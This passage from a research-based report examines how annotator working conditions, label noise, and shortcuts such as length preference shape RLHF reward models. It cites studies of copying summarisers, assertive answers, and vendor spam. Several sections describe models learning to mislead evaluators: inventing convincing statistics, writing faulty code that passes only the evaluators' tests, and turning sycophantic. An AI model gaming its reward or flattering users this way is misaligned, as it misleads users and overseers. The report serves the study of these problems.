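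When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed, which would make their judgments more accurate. Or the most confident person may have persuaded the rest, which would not necessarily improve accuracy.

Pooling wasn't the project's main protection anyway. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, because they preferred to cover more comparisons.

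### Gold questions

Gold questions, which experts have already answered, catch individuals who do bad work. The client can then retrain or remove them.

Short tests pass some weak annotators and fail some good ones. If passing takes 16 correct answers out of 20, someone who is 90% accurate passes about 96% of the time, and someone who is 70% accurate passes about 24% of the time. A longer test separates the two better but takes more expert time.

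A mistaken answer key is harder to deal with. If the experts wrote the key from the guideline without the handrail rule, annotators who repeat its mistake pass, and anyone who notices the missing handrail loses marks. If the experts applied the handrail rule anyway, the test can expose the problem, but only if the client checks the results question by question. When nearly everyone fails the same question, the guideline is more likely to be at fault than the annotators.

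*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found that 9% of the papers that used human annotation reported using gold questions. Of the papers where combining labels made sense, 34% reported using majority voting, and almost half didn't explain how they had combined the labels.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's reliability and the correct labels together, without gold questions. For a project that labels harassment, it works like this:

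1. Take the majority answer as a first guess for each comment.
2. Use these guesses to build an error table for each annotator, recording how often that person flags comments that seem harassing and how often they flag comments that seem harmless.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each comment is harassing, which gives reliable annotators more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

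Suppose half the comments are harassing. Ana flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones, while Ben and Carl each flag 60% of the harassing ones and 30% of the harmless ones. The probability that only Ana flags a comment is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is harassing and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is harmless. A comment that only Ana flags therefore has about an 85% chance of being harassing, so the method labels it harassing even though the majority did not flag it.

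*Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) criticises the assumption that all items with the same true label are equally hard. Under this assumption, an annotator who spots every open insult but no polite threats gets one average error rate, which is wrong for both. The method that relies on this assumption also needs several labels per item. In simulations for *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), a related method's estimates of annotators' reliability depended heavily on how many people had labelled each item.

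Errors that annotators share do more damage than independent ones. If four annotators follow a guideline that overlooks polite threats and a fifth flags them, the calculation that combines their labels starts from the majority's answer. It counts the fifth annotator's flags as false alarms, rates that person as the least accurate of the five and gives their labels less weight. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) compares some later methods that allow for correlation between annotators. These methods can stop the labels of annotators who copy one another from counting as several independent judgments, but the labels alone can't prove that the group is wrong.

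Researchers have begun to estimate reliability while training on preference comparisons too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this improves results, although one of its two datasets didn't record which annotator supplied each label. It also warns that larger models may cope better with noise without removing systematic conflicts between annotators.

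### Training on wrong labels

Some errors get past all these checks. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* cites estimates that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are wrong. The estimate for TACRED, a dataset for finding relations between people and organisations in text, is 24%.

A reward model can still learn from such data because training itself pools labels to some extent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 80% of annotators prefer answer A, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The result is the same whether one pair has labels from many people or many similar pairs have one label each.

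This may explain why the reward model in OpenAI's 2020 project didn't improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators who often disagreed with others. Keeping labels that annotators had given with low confidence also worked better than dropping them. Someone who is right 65% of the time still supplies information, and removing their labels leaves less data to train on. But OpenAI paid these annotators by the hour, trained them and dismissed the weakest, so the results don't show that a reward model can be trained well on labels from people who click at random.

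More recent experiments add errors deliberately. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 preference comparisons, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, halving the gap took 32.6%. Accuracy, or how often the model picked the answer that annotators had preferred, fell much less. The figures below are for the smaller model.

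| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss the damage at 10%, even though the model's output has changed on one pair in nine.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful if the right answer still scores higher, so Wu also tested how well the reward models chose between answers. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the share of reversed labels rose, the picks improved less on a random choice. At 50% they didn't improve on it at all, which was inevitable because the labels then contain no information. More worryingly, even that reward model gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so its scores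 didn't reveal the problem. It had also learned to score longer answers higher.

Wu measured the quality of the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test counted a mistake as correct if the original annotators shared it. The larger model tolerated about twice as much corruption as the smaller one. Commercial reward models are larger still, so they may tolerate more.

### Errors on close comparisons

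The effect of errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed. Real errors probably resemble the more damaging version, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). But Wu reversed all the close pairs, and careless annotators would get about half of them right by luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a shared bias than about the effect of carelessness.

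*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models remained competitive when 25% of labels were random, though their performance fell more on difficult conversations and reasoning than on safety. Even systematic shifts in how annotators used the rating scale barely mattered, presumably because the better answer still scores higher if everyone rates every answer too generously.

Developers can also correct for errors during training. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that its method worked well with 20% and 40% of labels reversed, including when the reversals fell mostly on close pairs. The researchers added these errors themselves, but a developer doesn't know how many errors a dataset contains. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates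 39% for the same dataset.

### Reversing labels that a model disputes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, repaired labels without knowing the right answers. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label where the model gave the rejected answer a higher score. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's summary comparisons. They then trained a small language model on each version of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

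| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| As annotators gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| With disputed labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, the gain on summaries could easily be chance, but the gain on HH-RLHF is too large for that. The HH-RLHF gain supports the engineering view in one way, because software improved the data without anyone asking why annotators had made mistakes. It also shows that the mistakes did harm, since training on the original HH-RLHF labels barely beat no preference training at all.

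Reversing disputed labels succeeded where OpenAI's attempt to filter its annotators failed, possibly because reversing labels keeps all the data, while dropping an annotator discards their good labels along with the bad.

The same procedure can entrench an error that most annotators share. If most of them choose the longer answer without checking the facts, the reward model learns to prefer longer answers too. Its scores then conflict with the labels of the few who read carefully and chose a short, correct answer, and the procedure reverses those labels. An AI judge that also favoured longer answers would rate the result as an improvement. Xu and colleagues told their judge to favour concise answers, which makes this particular bias less likely to explain their gain.

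### Choices that annotators barely remember

Shared influences can sway annotators most when they don't feel strongly about an answer. Wu tested how firmly people hold such preferences by having 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, the next page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. On four pairs per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it.

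People failed to object on 91% of these 200 occasions. In 21% of cases, they explained their choice by praising something found only in the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the switch. Psychologists call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

The 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary annotation software doesn't swap answers, and the page hid the alternative, which made the swap harder to notice. The result is more useful as a warning that a common check, asking annotators to justify their choices, may not reveal weak labels. The explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

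If weakly held judgments varied at random, pooling many people's ratings would still cancel out the errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a case where the variation apparently wasn't random. In the dataset they used, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The half who rated similar prompts less consistently also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, which shouldn't happen so often if their errors cancelled out.

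High ratings and consistency may go together partly because someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model, and their results don't link inconsistency to any particular working condition.

### Which conditions cause errors that survive

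A vote can remove an error only if most annotators still get the item right. This rule gives the following predictions for the working conditions studied so far.

| Condition | Likely errors | Would pooling remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Different slips by different people | Mostly, unless each person misses more than half of the rare items |
| Low piece rates | Random clicking, or a shortcut that many people discover | The clicking, but not the shortcut |
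| Tight time limits | Wrong answers on hard items | Only where most people still have enough time |
| A missing or mistaken rule | The same wrong answer from nearly everyone | No |
| Fear of rejection | Guessing what the majority will say | No, and agreement will rise |
| High turnover | Beginners' mistakes | Mostly, if experienced people label the same items |

Distress would belong with the errors that survive if it pushed a whole team in one direction, which nobody has shown.

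Low pay and tight time limits could cause errors that cancel out or errors that don't, depending on whether hurried people guess or all take the same shortcut. A client could test this by giving some annotators more time and guaranteed payment, then comparing their majority answers with those of annotators working on the same items under the normal conditions. If the answers still differ when both groups are large, collecting more votes under the normal conditions won't remove the difference.

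## How rushed preference judgments reach the trained model

An annotator who doesn't have time to check two long chatbot answers still has to pick one. Choosing the longer answer, or the one with the more confident tone or neater headings, is as quick as clicking at random and picks the better answer more often, because careful answers are often longer. Random clicks mostly weaken what a reward model learns from other annotators, as the experiments with reversed labels showed. But when many annotators share a shortcut, the reward model learns to favor the same features, and reinforcement learning can make that preference much stronger than it was in the labels.

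### How training magnifies a small preference

Suppose half the annotators on a project read carefully and the other half are rushed. They compare two equally good answers, one longer than the other. The careful annotators split evenly, but 70% of the rushed ones pick the longer answer, so it gets 60% of all votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these votes scores the longer answer higher by

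ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because without one the chatbot can end up producing high-scoring gibberish. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, give the best result that this kind of training can reach:

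P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score. The formula multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.405/β), or about 57.7 when β = 0.1. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the longer one about 98% of the time.

The table shows how often the trained model would give the longer answer for other values.

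| Votes for the longer answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, training reproduces the annotators' split, and smaller values exaggerate it. OpenAI used 0.1 for news summaries in 2019 and 0.05 in a follow-up project in 2020. At those values, even a 51% preference would visibly affect the model, although a client would need roughly 10,000 comparisons of equally good answers to tell 51% from an even split.

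The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The reward model learns the annotators' preference exactly and applies it to new answers.
- The developer uses the scores on their original scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 1. If the original standard deviation had been 2, the gap would have halved and the odds would have been only 7.6 to 1.
- Training reaches the best possible result. In one of the 2019 tests it was still well short after two million practice answers.
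- The two answers are equally good and start out equally likely.

The last assumption matters most, because in practice length competes with quality. Suppose the two effects add up. If the longer answer contains an obvious mistake that 90% of annotators would reject when the answers are the same length, the mistake lowers its score by 2.20 points and the shorter answer wins easily. But if the mistake is subtle and only 55% would reject it, the score drops by just 0.20 points, half of what the extra length adds. With β = 0.1, training then favours the longer, wrong answer by almost 8 to 1. Rushed annotators make this outcome more likely because they both reward length and miss more of the subtle mistakes.

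In a 2020 OpenAI project, Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of a summarising model against the same reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the model they started with. As the penalty weakened, annotators liked the summaries more at first, then less. At the weakest penalty, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. The experiment doesn't show which flaws in the reward model were responsible, or whether rushed labels caused any of them.

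### The summariser that copied

The 2019 project is the best-known case in which a shortcut may have shaped a model. Ziegler and colleagues had freelancers, hired through the data vendor Scale AI, choose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. They collected 60,000 choices for each of their main models. The model was learning from the labels while the freelancers were still working, so the labels had to come back very quickly, and Scale changed its usual quality checks to allow this. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels, and the researchers often discovered drops in quality only after training had finished.

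The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the model copied because copying is an easy way to be accurate, and because the instructions told annotators to penalise made-up information but not copying. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. A version first trained on human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate, so annotators who preferred the copying model had a good reason.

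Accuracy doesn't obviously explain why the copying model beat summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that annotators who mainly looked for copied sentences could work quickly, because "checking for copying is very easy". They didn't test this interpretation. A fast turnaround also doesn't prove that each annotator was short of time, because the deadline applies to the whole batch and a vendor can meet it by hiring more people.

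The agreement figures weakly support the shortcut explanation. Two annotators chose the same one of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, while an annotator and a researcher did so only 38% of the time, as we would expect if annotators shared a rule that the researchers didn't use. When the task was to choose the happiest continuation of a story, annotators agreed more with researchers (44%) than with one another (38%), which looks more like random error. However, the margins of error are wide, and the paper's main text contradicts the 38% figure for Reddit summaries, giving the agreement between researchers and annotators as 46%.

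### What OpenAI changed a year later

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour. Besides the chat room and office hours, they offered paid training and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. Before comparing two summaries, annotators had to write down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post, which makes it harder to judge a summary by looking for copied sentences. Annotators still faced time pressure, because OpenAI kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

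On the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most often, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, and two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because picking one of two summaries at random produces 50% agreement, while picking one of four produces 25%. The correction for chance used in Cohen's kappa makes the projects roughly comparable. After correction, agreement between researchers was about 0.48 on Reddit summaries in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the task had apparently not become easier. Agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 0.17 (or 0.28, using the figure in the 2019 text) to 0.54.

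That is a large improvement, but better working conditions were only one of many changes.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of labels | Continuous, during training | In large batches |
| Annotators | Freelancers working through Scale | Hourly-paid annotators from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge |
| Question | Which of four summaries is best? | Which of two is better, and how confident are you? |
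| Instructions | A few criteria and about 100 examples | Criteria in order of importance, worked examples and regular feedback |
| Labelling software | Scale's | OpenAI's own website |
| Summarising model | 774 million parameters | Up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point for the main results | A general language model | A model already trained on human-written summaries |
| Reddit data | An existing dataset | The same dataset, filtered for quality |

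The choice of starting model alone could account for much of the drop in copying. In 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues started from a model trained on human-written summaries, copying of whole sentences fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, even though they collected labels in the same way. The 2020 project therefore can't show that hourly pay and office hours fixed the problem. It is better evidence that well-supported annotators can learn to apply a client's standard, although nobody knows how much of that support they needed.

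The second project also casts doubt on part of the shortcut explanation. The hourly-paid annotators still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating the sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which annotators had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. The freelancers in 2019 may therefore have been right to prefer copied sentences for many of the news articles.

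In 2019, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020, simple copying did poorly with annotators. This makes a shortcut by the 2019 annotators a more plausible explanation for the Reddit result. But the 2020 team had also removed very short human-written summaries, which were often bad, so the copied sentences were compared with better summaries.

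Length bias persisted even under the better working conditions. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version and whether the reward model scored it higher. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was more biased towards length than the people whose judgments it was trained on. Perhaps length is easier to learn than the quality that tends to come with it. Adjusting for length lowered the share of people who preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones by about five points, to roughly 65%.

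### Confident answers with hidden mistakes

Annotators seem to miss more false statements in confident answers than in cautious ones. False statements made confidently are also much harder to find than copied sentences, which software can detect easily. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several chatbots answer in an authoritative or a cautious tone. One group of annotators on Prolific rated the overall quality of the answers, and another marked their errors. The researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

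Annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Tone also led them to report more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Some of this may be legitimate, since an answer that is more likely to be correct needs less hedging. But in a separate experiment with 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A developer who trains on overall ratings could therefore get a model that answers everything confidently and is sometimes wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of rated quality.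 They call this evidence preliminary, because the two models differed in many other ways.

These annotators were paying attention. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, annotators rated it lower than the answer next to it over 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question, so a bad first impression apparently affected the rest of their ratings. A client who used such items as gold questions would have approved nearly all of these annotators without noticing the effect of tone on their ratings.

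Hosking and colleagues didn't vary annotators' time limits or how they were paid. Looking up a claim takes minutes, so time limits and piece rates should make the problem worse, but people with no deadline may also skip the check when an answer sounds right. The researchers suggest that using trained annotators with better incentives might reduce the bias, but they didn't test this.

### Three minutes to check an argument

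*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether RLHF made a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

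After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but the output was barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators also approved many more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
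| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This study can't show that time pressure corrupts training, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Evaluators had the same time limit before and after RLHF, so the limit can't explain the change. A test of time pressure would need another group with an hour for each passage. Wen and colleagues also paid well for accuracy. On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, which comes to $60 an hour for someone who used all three minutes each time and was always right.

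The first two rows of the table give some reason to doubt that hurry was the main cause. One reward model was trained on judgments that earlier researchers had collected from people told to do their best, with no time limit. The other was trained on judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, often quickly and with no training. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the first model and 23.5 with the second. If hurry were the main cause, the first increase should have been much smaller. This is only a rough comparison, because the two sets of judgments also covered different kinds of questions.

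Flaws in the reward mattered. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. After ordinary RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

The programming task comes closest to showing how a single shortcut affects a trained model. In a pilot, students had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests in a much larger set. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test that evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. One faulty program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for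 the original model's program. The reward did not use annotators' labels, so the result shows what a model can learn from a shortcut but does not measure how often annotators take one.

### Alarming words in harm ratings

Annotators in a hurry might also judge how dangerous a request is by its most alarming words, which could affect a model's safety training. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, annotators saw two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The request that mentioned ignoring alarms got an average harm rating of 79.6 out of 100, while the one that mentioned suppressing the automatic shutdown got 64.7. A quarter of annotators gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart. But the two other pairs of equivalent requests had almost identical averages, so wording doesn't always have this effect.

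Leaving out inconsistent annotators changed many majority verdicts in this dataset, and the choice of annotators also changed verdicts in small panels. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

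Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether rushing caused the inconsistent ratings, though it is a plausible cause. They report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of it. Those findings would fit if working conditions played a part, but they also fit the researchers' own explanation, that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked.

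### Length and flattery in newer data

Recent preference data still favours longer answers, though sometimes only slightly. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers that people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected 940, a difference of less than 2%. The calculation with β suggests that even a small difference can affect the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length bias in the preferences.

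Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now correct for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave reward models longer and shorter answers to school maths questions. An older model favoured the wordy answers, while some of the best current ones were biased against them. Correcting for length can also do harm when people have good reason to want a longer answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two ways of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

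Removing one shortcut may also leave others in place. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites a finding that reward models still favoured certain formats after a correction for length. People don't always prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people had rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and at least as heavily formatted. Votes like these could help a developer distinguish a preference for detail from a preference for padding, but only if enough annotators read closely enough to cast them.

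The same votes can also teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or defer to them. Suppose a user insists that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. One answer agrees warmly and the other politely says that it isn't safe. An annotator who looks up the medicine will choose the second, but one with only 30 seconds may choose the first because it is more pleasant. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which training on human preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of truth. *Reward Bias Substitution* says that annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers, and cites 2026 research that found the same pattern across preference datasets.

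None of these findings shows how much of the sycophancy comes from rushed judgments. More time should help in the medicine example, where the annotator can look up the answer. It would probably help less when a user asks for an opinion on a poem, because an annotator can read both replies carefully and still prefer the flattering one.

### Experts who could take their time

The best recent evidence on unhurried experts comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written legal work such as client advice and draft arguments. The researchers had prompted the AI for excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on a judgment, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. They compared the same three versions in pairs, so they didn't have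 to read everything afresh each time.

The lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but those versions also tended to be longer. To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues had the AI rewrite the weaker version to be the longer one, and asked lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better version. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the preference for length may also be sound judgment, since a legal memo that covers more exceptions is usually both longer and better.

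Lawyers who scored each document against a detailed rubric took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes, but gave the better version the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half). The slower method was less accurate on this test, but the "better" versions were mostly longer, so a method that reduced the influence of length could do worse here even if it improved the lawyers' judgment.

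Together with OpenAI's 2020 project, this suggests that a developer can't get rid of length bias just by hiring experts or relaxing a deadline. Annotators may use the extra time to check facts, or they may finish early. The 2020 project went further by making annotators write down what they had learned from each summary.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either, although an AI has no deadline or piece rate. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in six-turn conversations the difference was 3 places. As with the lawyers, some of the longer answers may have deserved the higher rank.

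## Spam and chatbot-written answers at data vendors

Annotators can save even more time by submitting nonsense or pasting the task into a chatbot instead of judging the answers themselves. Clients and vendors have complained about both on commercial projects, and several researchers have measured how often they happen. The causes are harder to establish because the vendors with the most complaints tend to have both poor working conditions and weak checks on who is working.

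### Scale AI's work for Google and Meta

Specialists in Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 that the magazine Inc. obtained. They describe large amounts of spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed annotators' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether annotators had them. Scale paid many of the spammers anyway. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from.

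Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The claim about safeguards could be true even if the documents are genuine, because they describe what annotators submitted, not what Google received. Suppose 30% of submissions were spam and reviewers kept all the good work. Spam would make up 4% of the delivered data if reviewers removed 90% of it, and 18% if they removed half. The former manager said Scale had too few people to track down the spammers, but nobody has published an error rate for the delivered data.

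Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Two months later, TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reported that researchers at TBD Labs, a Meta unit that develops new models, considered Scale's data low quality and preferred its competitors Surge and Mercor. The sources were anonymous, but the complaint is more credible because Meta had a strong financial reason to prefer Scale. The problem may have been a lack of expertise rather than spam. According to TechCrunch, Scale built its business on a large, low-cost workforce for simple labelling, while training newer models requires doctors, lawyers and scientists. Honest annotators without the right training would also produce poor data.

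Lost customers are weaker evidence of bad data. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale days after Meta's investment. A company might well leave a vendor that a competitor has just bought into, even if the data is good. But Johnivan (2025) reports in *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* that OpenAI said it had decided to leave well before the deal.

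casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a post by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, blames cheap labour and mass hiring without proper vetting. Casilli cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If that is right, Scale had already hired people who could have done better work. But low pay and poor vetting occurred together, so the case can't show how much spam either of them caused.

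### When cheating pays

A hypothetical annotator earns €10 for a task that takes 20 minutes, or €30 an hour. A chatbot cuts the time to five minutes, leaving 15 minutes to earn another €7.50. If each chatbot-written answer carries a 1% risk of a ban, the annotator gains on average by cheating unless a ban would cost them more than €750.

- Someone who expects to earn €1,200 a month for another year would lose €14,400, so honest work pays better.
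- Someone who expects the project to end in two weeks would lose about €550, so cheating pays.
- Someone who can easily open another account would lose almost nothing, whatever the rate.

Doubling the pay rate wouldn't change any of these decisions, because it would double both the value of the time saved and the income at risk. Making the work last longer could change the second decision, but only better identity checks would change the third.

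If job insecurity is the main cause, spam should fall when annotators can expect steady work. If weak identity checks are the main cause, spam should fall when vendors verify who is working, even if pay and job security stay the same. Some people also suspect that high pay attracts impostors. If so, spam should be worst on expert projects, because a rate of $150 an hour is most tempting to people who couldn't earn it honestly.

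### How often people use chatbots

Vendors don't publish figures on chatbot use, so the best measurements come from platforms where researchers recruit people directly. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained software to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries as more likely than not to be a chatbot's, and 15 when the researchers required near certainty. The resulting estimate of 33–46% became well known, but it comes from a small sample and a task that is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

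*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) produced similar estimates the next month from a larger study on Prolific.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people's opinions about drones while software recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use when someone copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

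*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a more recent experiment on how people and machines interpret texts, found no chatbot use among its Prolific participants. The detection software Pangram classified every comment they submitted as entirely human.

| Study | Data collected | Platform | Approximate hourly pay | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | $15 | 33–46% |
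| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | £9 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | $15 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | $15 | 83.7% |
| *Generative Gap Filling* | Published 2026 | Prolific | $12 | 0 of 456 comments |

The tasks and methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. The most useful comparison is between Xu and Malkin's two groups of about 50 people, one on Mechanical Turk and one on Prolific, who did the same survey for the same pay. All lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, while none did on Prolific. This suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together, or were one person with several accounts.

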